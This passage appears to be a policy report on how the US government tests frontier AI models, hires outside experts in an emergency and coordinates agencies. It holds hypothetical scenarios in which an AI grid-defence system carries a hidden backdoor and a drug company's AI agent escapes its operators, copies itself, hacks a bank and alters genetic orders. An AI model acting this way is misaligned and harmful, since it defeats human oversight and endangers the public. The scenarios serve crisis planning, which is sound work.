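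The order leaves out some important cases. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing biological viruses would fall below the threshold. The testing period ends when a developer shares its model with partners, so a model that the company uses only internally might never enter it. Deciding which models are covered is also difficult in practice, because officials need to test a model to learn whether it is above the threshold, but the order provides for access only to models that are. Developers can ask for a determination earlier and presumably have to provide some access for it, but the order does not specify how much.

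Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, according to a White House official cited in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Three days later, the administration briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Smaller AI companies were unhappy. Companies that officials had not briefed would have to decide whether to join without being able to read the framework.

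The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) or by mid-October. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to keep it private "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Publishing the benchmark's questions would make cheating easier, but that does not explain why the administration would hide which companies are eligible or what happens after a bad result.

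American open-weight models are exempt from US frontier model reviews, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026). The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds because nobody can recall such a model once people have downloaded it, so the government's only chance to find a problem in time is before release. The exemption may still help American companies compete with Chinese ones that give their models away.

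The order does not authorise mandatory licensing, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) refers to a "de facto" licensing system, and events over the summer make that description plausible. After the export controls on Anthropic in June, developers could hardly assume that ignoring an official request would have no consequences. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its most advanced model to government-approved partners. OpenAI called this approach unsustainable but worked closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 on 9 July.

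In a crisis, the most useful result of the reviews would probably be that testers already knew how the model normally behaves, whom to call at the company and what confidentiality rules apply. The order covers only the period before release, so after an incident the government would have to rely on the Commerce centre's separate agreements or the company's goodwill.

### Testing in Britain and the European Union

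The UK AI Security Institute, founded by the British government in 2023, does similar work with far more money. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts the Commerce centre's budget at about one-eighth of the institute's, while Transformer says the institute has almost six times the centre's budget. The ratios differ because only one includes the American loan. Either implies a British budget of $80 million to $90 million a year. The institute has roughly 100 staff, at least three times as many as the centre.

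The British institute's results are also easier to find than those of the Commerce Department's centre. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the companies' safety documents listed several weaknesses that the British institute had discovered and none from the American centre. The centre may have found weaknesses that went unreported, since developers decide what to include in these documents and the White House had told the centre to stop publishing.

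The British institute cannot order a company to do anything either. Its influence comes partly from its contacts inside government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, so a warning from the institute could reach the prime minister without passing through several departments.

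The institute is vulnerable because American companies own most of the models it wants to test. Conner lists as an open question whether the US government's unpublished framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the institute could lose its early access to the most advanced models, and the Commerce centre would lose a partner with more staff.

The EU has instead given a public body legal powers over developers. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. The Act allows it to demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

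The EU AI Office's powers to demand access to models would help if a developer refused to cooperate, but using them takes longer than asking a willing company. Before evaluating a model, the office has to consult a board of member states' representatives, and it must give the developer formal reasons for requesting access. It also needs staff who can evaluate the model once it has access. The British institute has such staff but has to ask developers for access. A government preparing for an AI crisis would want both the staff and the legal power to require access.

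### An intelligence agency or a civilian body

By May 2026 the Trump administration was divided over how much of the testing to give to the intelligence agencies. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku) quotes a source who called the dispute between Commerce officials and national security aides a "knife fight". The executive order seemed to favour the security side, but the later arrangement had Commerce manage the reviews and the NSA's director decide which models they cover.

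The best argument for having the NSA test models is that it knows about real attacks. To judge whether a model makes the country less safe, testers need to know what foreign hackers can already do, and much of that information is secret. The NSA can also try a model against classified networks, as it reportedly did with Mythos. During a test, a model may find serious flaws in widely used software, and an agency used to keeping secrets is less likely to leak those flaws before anyone can fix them.

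Secrecy also makes the results harder to check and to use. The NSA's director helps set the threshold for a covered model and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that experts outside the process cannot catch errors. If the threshold were too high, an attack might be the first sign of the mistake. In an emergency, a hospital's security staff or a foreign ally might need the results but lack permission to see them. Gold's sources warned that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate the testing.

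Much of the AI industry wants Commerce to be its main contact, and OpenAI publicly urged the government to keep evaluations in a civilian agency. Companies might be more open with testers who do not also work for a spy agency, especially if they have foreign customers. But they also like the Commerce centre because it is small, cannot punish them, and belongs to a department whose main purpose is economic growth. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre to another department, such as Energy, because that purpose could conflict with safety.

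Testing for some dangers requires more secret information than testing for others. The case for involving the NSA is strong for cyberattacks on government networks but much weaker for biology, where its staff have no obvious advantage over the national laboratories. According to Horizon, Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, expects a biological equivalent of Mythos soon, though many others are sceptical. If Ball is right, a testing system designed mainly around hacking will be poorly suited to the next emergency.

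Budd proposes letting the Commerce centre and the NSA work together, which they already do to some extent. The centre could deal with companies and run most tests, and send the few that require secret information to cleared staff elsewhere. Britain does something similar by pairing a civilian institute with an intelligence agency's cybersecurity specialists. The arrangement depends on each side sharing its results quickly, which is less likely if they compete for control.

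The Federation of American Scientists suggests bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess how the government evaluates models. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and they do not depend on money from AI companies. They would be less independent of the government, because several already work under contract for the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. They could catch technical mistakes, but they might be slower to challenge a decision that mattered to their main customer.

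### Reporting to the White House

In November the Associated Press, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, reported that officials at the Commerce centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, and it is not publicly known which office is involved or what staff have to report.

Supporters think a closer connection could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The events of June support the point about attention. The centre had tested Fable 5, but its results made little difference because the important conversations were happening elsewhere. While Fall held technical meetings, Lutnick and Bessent had the president's attention, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The centre's work would be more useful if its director could call the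 White House chief of staff on the day of a crisis.

Critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Keeping the centre inside Commerce had not protected it from interference. Before the informal arrangement, the White House removed one director, had an announcement deleted and stopped the centre from publishing. A direct line to the White House might make interference easier, though, because officials there could discourage an unwelcome conclusion before anyone wrote it down. With the reports unpublished, outsiders could not compare them with what officials said in public.

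The British example suggests that a testing body can be close to the head of government and still publish its findings. Leung advises the prime minister, while the institute's findings appear in developers' documents. But this arrangement also depends on political support, and a future prime minister could end it.

Congress could give the Commerce centre some protection by writing its duties into law, as the AI Security and Innovation Act would do. A future administration could still ignore the centre's advice, but could not easily abolish the centre. Transformer reports that neither the government nor AI companies are legally required to listen to it. A law requiring the president's advisers to see the centre's results before deciding whether to restrict a model would address the failure in June more directly than a larger budget would.

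## How outside experts are brought into government in an emergency

The Commerce testing centre is small, so in a serious AI emergency the government would have to borrow people from companies, universities and other organisations. Surge capacity is the ability to do this within days or weeks. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, November 2025) concluded that the United States lacked it for AI. Even the quicker ways of hiring an outside expert routinely took three to six months.

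The Institute for Law & AI and two other research groups wrote the report together. They interviewed current and former officials, consulted AI specialists outside government, and compared the laws that let agencies skip the usual competition for jobs. For each law, they asked questions such as whom an agency can hire, how long hiring takes, who pays and what work the person may do. They also surveyed practitioners about plausible emergencies and wrote seven scenarios to find out which skills a response would need.

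This method works well for legal obstacles, since the rules are public. It is less useful for estimating the number of experts, because AI companies are reluctant to disclose who works on what, and the interviews suggested that the government has no full list even of its own AI specialists with security clearances.

### Skills and where to find them

In one scenario, an AI system that defends the power grid stops flagging a certain kind of intrusion around the time a hostile state invades a US ally. The grid's operators suspect a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an outsider can trigger. Leaving the system on might help the attackers, but switching it off would leave the grid with older, less coordinated defences. O'Brien and colleagues sort the specialists the government might need into eight categories, and this scenario calls for six of them.

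| Skill | What these specialists could do in a crisis |
|---|---|
| Foundational research and safety engineering | Work out why a model behaves as it does and how to control it |
| Model evaluation and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) | Test what a model can do and trace harmful behaviour to its cause |
| Multi-agent safety | Stop AI agents from colluding or setting each other off |
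| Engineering, hardware and monitoring | Track a model's use of computing power, and roll it back or shut it down |
| Adversarial defence | Remove backdoors and protect model weights |
| Application security and abuse prevention | Block jailbreaks and instructions hidden in a model's input |
| Data integrity and forensics | Find out whether someone tampered with the training data |
| Systems safety and risk governance | Check a model's security controls against official standards |

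An appendix adds a ninth category, security engineering, for people who secure data centres and stored model weights. None of the categories covers power grids or viruses, so the AI specialists would have to work with experts in those subjects. Interviewees said that people with world-class knowledge of both AI and another relevant field are extremely rare. Without them, the crisis may end before specialists from the two fields understand each other.

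AI companies employ hundreds of people with nearly the full range of these skills and recent experience of the most advanced models. Federally funded research centres such as MITRE are the easiest to draw on, because many of their staff already have clearances and work on government projects, but they have too few specialists. Universities offer deep theoretical knowledge that can be hard to apply quickly. Non-profit groups and independent researchers fill narrower gaps, though government hiring filters may exclude a talented researcher who has only a bachelor's degree.

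### The legal routes

The table lists the main ways to bring in outside experts. Special government employee is a status an agency gives to someone it hires by another route.

| Route | Who can use it | How long it takes | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) | Staff of universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres, after 90 days in their job | Usually three to six months, sometimes a year | Lending by for-profit companies; supervising federal staff |
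| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone, whoever their employer is | Possibly quick, but the agency must review each role | Doing regular employees' work or covering staff shortages |
| Schedule A appointment | Usually anyone; one category is only for university teachers | Weeks or months, perhaps days for a critical need | Sharing salary costs with an employer; working more than 60 days a year in a critical-need job |
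| Special government employee | People expected to serve no more than 130 days a year | As long as the underlying appointment | Working on matters that affect their own finances |
| Contract | Companies and other organisations | Weeks to two months for an order under an existing agreement, often several months or more for a new one | Making decisions reserved for officials; directing federal staff |

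An IPA assignment lets the lending organisation keep paying the expert's salary, so the government can get help for little or nothing. It would suit staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, but not staff of Anthropic or Google DeepMind. An agency cannot certify a new lender as eligible until it has a particular person in mind. The certification is permanent and other agencies can rely on it, so one assignment before a crisis could make later ones faster.

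The government can appoint company staff as experts and consultants. It pays them at most about $163,000 a year (the 2025 limit), while leading AI researchers can earn millions, but appointees can waive government pay and keep their company salary. A bigger obstacle is that they may not do the work of regular employees, so an agency that already has a team testing models could find it harder to bring in more testers than an agency with no such team. Agencies have also made little use of these appointments. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, had nine unpaid experts and consultants in the 2021 financial year.

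Schedule A lists exceptions to competitive hiring. Appointments under its category for critical needs last 30 days, can be extended once for another 30, and cover work that an agency's own staff already do. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring rules, can create new categories without waiting for Congress, so it could create one for AI emergencies, but it could not raise the pay.

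Someone with special government employee status can keep receiving a company salary while doing paid government work, which is illegal for nearly all other federal employees. The status also relaxes some conflict-of-interest rules.

Contractors' staff avoid most of those rules because they are not federal employees. When there is "unusual and compelling urgency", an agency can award a contract without full competition, and some existing contracts let it move people to a new task. A few agencies can also sign more flexible deals called other transaction agreements, which the government used during the Covid-19 pandemic, but these are mainly for research and prototypes, and the Commerce Department has no power to sign them.

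### Clearances, shares and later jobs

A Secret clearance typically takes several months. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most tightly controlled intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more, because investigators interview the applicant's relatives, colleagues and neighbours. Someone who already has a clearance may wait weeks or months for a second agency to accept it. New arrivals also need building passes, computers and accounts, which normally take a few more weeks.

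Non-citizens cannot get a security clearance, though an agency can sometimes give them limited access to classified information. This excludes much of the AI field. In 2022, non-citizens earned 59 percent of the AI-related doctorates awarded by American universities.

Agencies also often reject experts who have used an illegal drug in the past year, even if it was marijuana in a state that allows it. The official guidelines do not set a fixed period of abstinence. Some agencies overlook drug use from several years ago while others tolerate almost none, so an expert rejected by one agency might be acceptable to another.

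Company shares are another obstacle, because few people would give up years of stock for two weeks of government work. Federal criminal law bars government employees, including special government employees, from taking a substantial part in a matter that would directly affect their own finances. A conflict can arise as soon as a company grants someone shares, even if they cannot sell them yet.

Experts may also have to give up some work later. Someone who took a substantial part in a specific government matter can never represent anyone else before the government on that matter. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology interprets this rule cautiously and tells staff they cannot work on the same matter at all when they return. A researcher who spent a week examining a model for the government might have to drop a long-running project on the same incident.

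### An engineer needed on day three

Suppose the grid's defensive system uses a commercial model. On day three, investigators learn of a safety engineer at the model's developer who knows how to find backdoors in it. The engineer is not a US citizen and owns shares in the company.

| Route | Could the engineer start on day three? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| IPA assignment | No | The employer is a for-profit company |
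| Expert or consultant appointment | Very unlikely | Shares, citizenship and the review of the role |
| Schedule A appointment for a critical need | Very unlikely | Shares and citizenship |
| Special government employee status | No | It still requires an appointment, and the ban on matters affecting the engineer's finances remains |
| Existing contract with the developer | Possibly, on unclassified work | The contract must allow a change of task |
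| New contract with the developer | Unlikely | Agreeing terms, even with competition waived |

The engineer's shares would be a serious obstacle to any federal appointment, because an inquiry into whether the model endangered the grid could easily affect their value. The agency might grant a waiver, but its lawyers would have to review the individual case. Schedule A has a separate category for hiring non-citizens when no qualified citizen is available, but investigators would have to show that they had looked for one. The general ban on unpaid work for the government has an exception for emergencies that threaten life or property. It might let the engineer volunteer, but it would not provide a clearance.

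It would probably be quickest to leave the engineer at the company and send government investigators there. The model and the developer's records are unlikely to be classified, so the engineer could start searching for the backdoor immediately. But if a spy had discovered what triggers it, investigators might not be allowed to tell the engineer what to look for. They would need someone with a clearance who understood the model well enough to test for that trigger.

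An American academic who owns no shares would avoid the worst obstacles but would still arrive too late, because three months of hiring that began on day three would end around day 93. The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise did not learn that AI agents were responsible until a week into the crisis, so a government that had asked for a forensics specialist on day three might have needed an expert in multi-agent safety by day ten.

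### Reserves, retainers and faster clearances

Agencies could complete the slowest steps before a crisis, since those steps do not depend on its details. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a national AI reserve corps, whose members would get clearances, keep their normal jobs and train together, perhaps twice a year. In an emergency they would serve as special government employees, with job protection like that of military reservists. Agencies could also keep contractors on retainer and pay them only for the hours they work. The Federal Emergency Management Agency already arranges contracts for goods and services before disasters.

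The clearances would be fairly cheap. A first Top Secret clearance costs an agency a little over $5,000, so clearing 300 people would cost at least $1.5 million. Exercises, administration and pay during a call-up would add to this. Keeping busy specialists interested through years without an emergency would probably be harder than covering these costs.

The choice of agency would affect who joined. The Department of Homeland Security has the most experience of emergencies, but some researchers at leading AI companies said they would be less likely to join a programme it ran. The National Institute of Standards and Technology knows AI better but has little experience of crises. A reserve run from the White House would carry prestige, but a new administration could easily drop it.

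Faster clearances would help experts who have not joined a reserve. Interim clearances let them start work before the full investigation ends, and one interviewee said the Pentagon had begun issuing these in days or weeks. But some agencies restrict people with interim clearances so heavily that they can do little useful work. O'Brien and colleagues also want agencies to agree on how to treat past drug use and to waive the usual standard for some essential experts. Their proposals would not make non-citizens eligible.

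The government has since adopted the idea of a reserve. The June memorandum NSPM-11 orders an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of "top non-governmental experts", in the words of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, the reserve would supply private-sector specialists as needed, but the memorandum does not specify how the government will create it. Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to government agencies, lists the reserve among the tasks due within 120 days, or by 3 October 2026.

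Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI* welcomes the order as recognition that surge capacity is a national security need. Small Wars Journal (2026) calls the reserve "novel and untested" and expects clearance times to be a problem. The Washington Examiner's *Will Trump's AI talent reserve succeed where the last one stalled?* suggests in its title that the idea has been tried before, and recalls how the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 led the United States to train a new generation of scientists and engineers. But an emergency reserve needs people who already have the skills, and most of them have demanding jobs.

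The reserve's usefulness three days into an emergency would depend on how many members had clearances, signed agreements and experience of working together, and on whether the administration accepted the people the agencies wanted. If the White House excluded reservists from Anthropic, as it removed Collin Burns as head of the Commerce testing centre, the reserve would lose some of the people who knew Anthropic's models best.

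Programmes with longer terms can put experts in place before an emergency, so they would already have passes, accounts and colleagues when it began. The administration launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 to recruit technologists for about two years. Schedule A allows fellowships and exchanges with industry that last up to four years, but agencies need time to set them up. Small Wars Journal describes an arrangement between the National Security Agency and Anthropic in which AI specialists with security clearances work on evaluating and securing commercial models.

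Hiring figures can make these programmes look better than they are. The Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 people for its AI Corps in 2024, but some had left by the time O'Brien and colleagues wrote their report. Many recruits also spend their time helping agencies use AI, which does not necessarily prepare them to examine a dangerous model.

### When employers need the same people

A company whose model has caused an emergency will want its best engineers to fix it, and other companies may have theirs checking their own models for the same fault. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that employers may refuse to release people. An organisation that lends someone under the IPA can also end the assignment at any time. Job protection would stop a company from firing a reservist for serving, but the company would still have to manage without that person.

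A reserve therefore has to be larger than the team the government expects to need. Suppose it had 20 people with each of the eight skills, 12 of whom worked for AI companies. If the companies kept all their staff, eight people would be left for each skill, or fewer than three per shift if they worked around the clock in three shifts. Recruiting more members from universities, non-profits and federally funded centres would help, although fewer of them have worked on the newest models.

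The government would often do better to leave the affected developer's engineers in place, where they have access to the model and its records. It could call up specialists from other companies to check the engineers' work. The developer might object to showing its secrets to a competitor's employee, so the two sides would need to agree on confidentiality terms before the crisis.

### Divided loyalties

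Experts on loan to government usually expect to return to their employers, and might unintentionally favour them. O'Brien and colleagues think this is less dangerous in an emergency than in an ordinary exchange, because the work is brief and technical and does not involve making policy.

The short duration of these assignments is only partly reassuring, because a technical finding can decide who pays for the damage or whether a product stays on sale. In June 2026, the case for restricting Claude Fable 5 depended partly on whether other models could find the same software flaws. An engineer on loan from Anthropic would have had an interest in finding that they could, while one from a competitor might have preferred to find that they couldn't.

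Agencies can keep borrowed experts out of decisions about their employers and away from information that would help those employers commercially. Congress could require agencies to report which experts they borrow, or ban those experts from working on regulations. The Pentagon already runs a personnel exchange with private companies under similar restrictions. When findings about a model are disputed, an agency could also have specialists from two competing companies examine it separately and explain any disagreement.

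Officials would still need their own staff to judge the results. Federal guidance requires agencies to have enough expertise to evaluate contractors' work and develop alternatives. An agency without AI specialists could not tell which of two borrowed experts was right, or notice a question that neither expert's employer wanted to raise.

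## Which agencies would act and who would coordinate them

Experts on loan to the government would need an agency to work for, and in an AI crisis it may not be obvious which one. An AI system that breaks into organisations' computers to get money might stop payments at a bank one day and shut down a water plant the next. Treasury officials know the bank and its regulators, but the water plant probably belongs to a town, and armies and spy agencies don't usually handle either.

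The powers needed to respond are just as scattered across departments. The commerce secretary can restrict exports of a model, the health secretary can declare a public health emergency, and the secretary of state can ask China for help, but none of them can use the others' powers. The measures players wanted in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise would involve at least five departments.

### What each agency controls and lacks

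| Agency | What it controls | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Sanctions, and the government's work on the security of banks | Long experience of AI, and dedicated money for its new clearinghouse for software flaws |
| Commerce | Export licences and the civilian centre for testing models | A clear power to take a model off the market at home |
| Energy | National laboratories, supercomputers and emergency orders to the power grid | Any task under the June executive order |
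| Homeland Security | CISA's network defence and federal disaster relief | Enough staff at CISA, and power over most private networks |
| Health and Human Services | Disease monitoring, medical stockpiles and public health emergency declarations | A task under either of the June directives |
| State | Talks with allies and rivals | Authority over the American companies that other countries would ask about |
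| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Investigations and lawsuits over unfair or deceptive business practices | Speed, since a case can take months or years |
| Office of Personnel Management | Federal hiring rules and the US Tech Force | Emergency responders of its own |
| State governments | Most public health orders, the police, the National Guard and many utility regulators | Routine access to secret intelligence and unreleased models |

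The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has one of the broadest roles and some of the worst staffing problems. It coordinates security guidance for 16 critical infrastructure sectors, from banking to water. According to Horizon, by June 2026 it had lost about a third of its staff and was on its third acting director.

CISA's emergency directives can require civilian government agencies to act within hours or days, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report by Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In 2024, CISA gave agencies two days to disconnect a remote-access product with a critical flaw. But it cannot give such an order to a private bank or to a cloud company hosting a runaway model. It can only publish the directive and encourage private companies to follow it.

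The president could add to these powers by declaring a national emergency, which makes more than 130 other legal powers available. Presidents most often use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets them block foreign transactions and impose sanctions. As Egan and colleagues point out, the act requires a threat that comes at least in substantial part from abroad. A foreign hacker who stole a model would clearly qualify. Government lawyers would have a much harder case if an American company lost control of its own model on American computers, although copies running abroad might strengthen their case.

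The Defense Production Act gives the president broad power over domestic industry. Its main provisions had expired by November 2025, when Egan and colleagues wrote, and Congress had not yet renewed them. Even when such a law is in force, officials have to know that it exists and which department can use it. A model could spread widely while lawyers in several departments work this out.

### Who leads under the June directives

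The June executive order (EO 14409) and the memorandum NSPM-11 divide most of the federal government's new AI security work among agencies. The table lists the main tasks, except for the review of new models.

| Task | Directive | Who leads | Whom the leaders must consult or work with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order civilian agencies to defend their networks | Order | Homeland Security, through CISA | Budget office, National Security Advisor, national cyber director |
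| Set up the clearinghouse for software flaws | Order | Treasury | National cyber director, National Security Agency (NSA), CISA |
| Look for grants to fund AI tools that detect flaws | Order | Budget office | National cyber director, CISA |
| Prosecute AI-enabled hacking | Order | Attorney general | Nobody named |
| Write a joint strategy for managing AI risks | Memorandum | Director of national intelligence, defence secretary, NSA director | Homeland Security, Energy, Treasury |
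| Plan secure computing centres | Memorandum | President's science adviser, budget office | Defence, Energy, director of national intelligence, NSA |
| Start a reserve of outside AI experts | Memorandum | Office of Personnel Management | Homeland Security and at least eight other officials |
| Plan how to work with allies on threats from foreign AI | Memorandum | State | Director of national intelligence |

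An agency that leads a task has to find staff for it and meet a deadline, while one that is only consulted can comment on a draft and go back to its other work. The consulted agency may therefore have nobody ready to respond in a crisis.

It is not always clear which agency leads, either. The president's order, as published in the Federal Register, makes the Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly responsible for developing the secret test of models' hacking abilities and the voluntary review scheme. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, lists the NSA as the lead for the test and the Treasury as the lead for the scheme. The agencies may have divided the work that way in practice, but the order does not assign those leads. The research service also told Congress that the proper roles for some of the technical work were unclear, and that the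 Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

Neither the order nor NSPM-11 includes the Department of Health and Human Services or the FTC. The order also leaves out the departments of State and Energy and the director of national intelligence. NSPM-11 includes those three but leaves out the Department of Commerce. NSPM-11 replaced the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which President Biden had addressed to the secretaries of both commerce and health.

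These omissions leave agencies' existing legal authority intact, as both directives state. The health secretary could still declare an emergency if someone used AI to make a virus. But the White House has not given the department a deadline for preparing or a role in the joint strategy, so any preparation depends on the department's own officials.

A more basic gap in NSPM-11 is that no official has the job of providing "AI incident response". The White House defines the term in the memorandum but does not use it anywhere else in the public text. A classified annex due by 3 September may fill this gap, but most hospitals, cloud companies and state officials cannot read it, so they may still not know whom to call.

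### The National Security Council's smaller role

The National Security Council (NSC) would traditionally fill such gaps by bringing the departments together. Horizon writes that the executive order does not assign the NSC a role, which is nearly right. The order requires CISA to consult the National Security Advisor once, about CISA's directives to civilian agencies, but gives the council nothing to lead or coordinate. Under NSPM-11, the advisor reviews the joint strategy on AI risks before publication.

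The council also has fewer staff than it did. In April 2025, President Trump dismissed several of them, including David Feith, the senior director for technology and national security. The following month, soon after Marco Rubio became acting National Security Advisor, the White House removed dozens more, many of whom were on loan from other agencies. Some press reports put the number above 100. The current size of the staff is uncertain, as is the number who work on AI.

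A small council staff has advantages. Critics in both parties had long complained that the staff micromanaged the departments, whose people usually know more about a bank failure or an epidemic. A department can also act faster if it does not need a White House committee's approval.

The president can still call the Principals Committee together at any time, but the council may have lost the preparation that makes such a meeting useful. Before the cabinet members meet, someone has to find out which agencies have relevant powers, get their options in writing, and notice if an official who is needed, such as the health secretary, is not on the invitation list. The national cyber director's office does some of this work for computer attacks, but nobody has a comparable assignment for an AI emergency that begins some other way.

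### Existing rules for emergencies

The main federal rules for responding to a large computer attack are in Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), which President Obama issued in 2016. Under the directive, the FBI leads the investigation and the effort to stop the attacker, the Department of Homeland Security helps victims protect and repair their systems, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence combines what the intelligence agencies know. The victim remains responsible for its own network.

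For a significant incident, the agencies form a Unified Coordination Group with the department responsible for the affected sector. Another group, which reports to the National Security Council's committees, settles policy questions, so the arrangement relies on the council for its highest level of coordination.

The National Cyber Incident Response Plan turns PPD-41 into more detailed procedures. According to Egan and colleagues, the government went eight years without substantially revising the plan. Officials published a draft update in late 2024 but had not finalized it by November 2025.

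The National Response Framework covers emergencies of every kind, including hurricanes, epidemics and attacks. Local and state officials usually respond first and ask for federal help when they need it. Federal departments provide that help through 15 support functions, such as transport, communications and public health, and each function has a lead agency. In March 2025, President Trump ordered a review of national preparedness policies, so some of these arrangements may change.

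Each of the three would cover some effects of a loss of control over an AI system, though none was written for that event. PPD-41 defines a cyber incident by the danger to computers, networks or data, regardless of what causes it. A runaway model that broke into a power company would count. A model that paid for its computers with lawfully obtained money and persuaded people to do things for it might not count until it damaged something. Under the framework, victims of either model would get food and medical help, but nobody is assigned to find the model and stop it.

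The FBI's methods are best suited to human attackers. Its agents can arrest a hacker, seize servers or offer a suspect a deal in return for information. Seizing servers would also work against an AI model, at least where the FBI could find every copy, but the other methods require a human suspect.

Wasil and colleagues found in 2024 that the National Preparedness Report, the government's regular assessment of its readiness for major threats, did not include AI risks. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told agencies to add AI to CISA's instructions for handling cyber incidents. Egan and colleagues want those instructions to distinguish between attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and failures or misuse of AI that endanger essential services. A different agency could lead the response to each, so officials would need to agree on the definitions before an emergency.

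### One incident that begins in two ways

In an invented scenario, a drug company's AI agent escapes its operators' control and copies itself to rented computers. To pay for them, it breaks into a regional bank and corrupts its payment records. To continue its research, it alters orders at a firm that makes genetic material, causing a laboratory to unknowingly produce a dangerous virus that infects one of its workers. The biology is speculative, but the scenario helps show how much the response depends on which kind of damage people notice first.

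If the bank's payments fail first, its staff will know within minutes. Federal rules require a bank to tell its main regulator about a serious computer incident within 36 hours of identifying it. The Treasury, the FBI and CISA already have procedures for working together on an attack on a bank and could form a coordination group within a day.

Investigators would read the bank's logs, notice that the intruder worked faster than a person could, and trace the connection to the rented computers. The FBI could get a warrant or ask the cloud company for help. By the end of the week, investigators might have found a copy of the model and records of what else it had done, including the altered genetic orders. Health officials could then isolate the infected worker before the virus spread far.

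If the outbreak comes first, the worker falls ill several days after being infected and sees a doctor, who tests for ordinary diseases. When more people become ill, the local or state health department takes charge. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, part of the federal health department, usually joins an investigation within a state at that state's request. Laboratory scientists might need another week or two to recognise that the virus is unusual.

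The FBI would join once somebody suspected a deliberate release, and its agents would naturally look for a person with a grudge, a terrorist group or a foreign state. Nobody would have an obvious reason to call CISA until investigators found the intrusion in the laboratory's ordering system. Meanwhile, the model would keep breaking into other companies.

| | Bank outage noticed first | Outbreak noticed first |
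|---|---|---|
| Who raises the alarm | The bank, within hours | Doctors, after days or weeks |
| Who leads the federal response | The FBI and CISA, with the Treasury | Health and Human Services, and later the FBI |
| Main legal powers | Warrants, bank supervision and sanctions on any foreign culprit | Emergency declarations, isolation and quarantine |
| Power to shut down the rented computers | A warrant, or the cloud company's cooperation | None until the FBI connects the outbreak to a computer |
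| Time until officials find the model (invented) | About a week | A month or more |

The health secretary's emergency declaration would release money and relax some rules for hospitals, and states could order people to isolate. These powers would help control a virus but would have no effect on a cloud account. The Treasury and the FBI, by contrast, might find the model quickly but not recognise the importance of the genetic orders.

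Egan and colleagues warn that it may be unclear whether a computer attack or an outbreak involves AI. It would partly solve this problem if every lead agency asked early whether AI was involved and had one place to take the evidence. Wasil and colleagues proposed a hotline staffed by people who can recognise AI emergencies, and a government unit that would alert the president's security advisers. Most calls would probably be false alarms, but even a wrong suspicion could lead someone to check the laboratory's computers in the first week.

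### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October 2026, is supposed to coordinate federal work on AI and the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious groups. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* lists a leadership team of four:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence
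- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management

Reports differ on how the four rank. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026) says Clayton is in charge. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) describes Clayton and Ferguson as leading it together, while Curi calls Kupor a co-chair. The most recent account, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), names Clayton as chair and the other three as vice chairs, and is probably the best guide to the current arrangement. The four report to the president and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff.

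Ruberry also lists the vice president, the secretaries of defence and the treasury, and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks as members. The list, which may be incomplete, omits the health secretary and the commerce secretary, whose department manages the reviews of new models.

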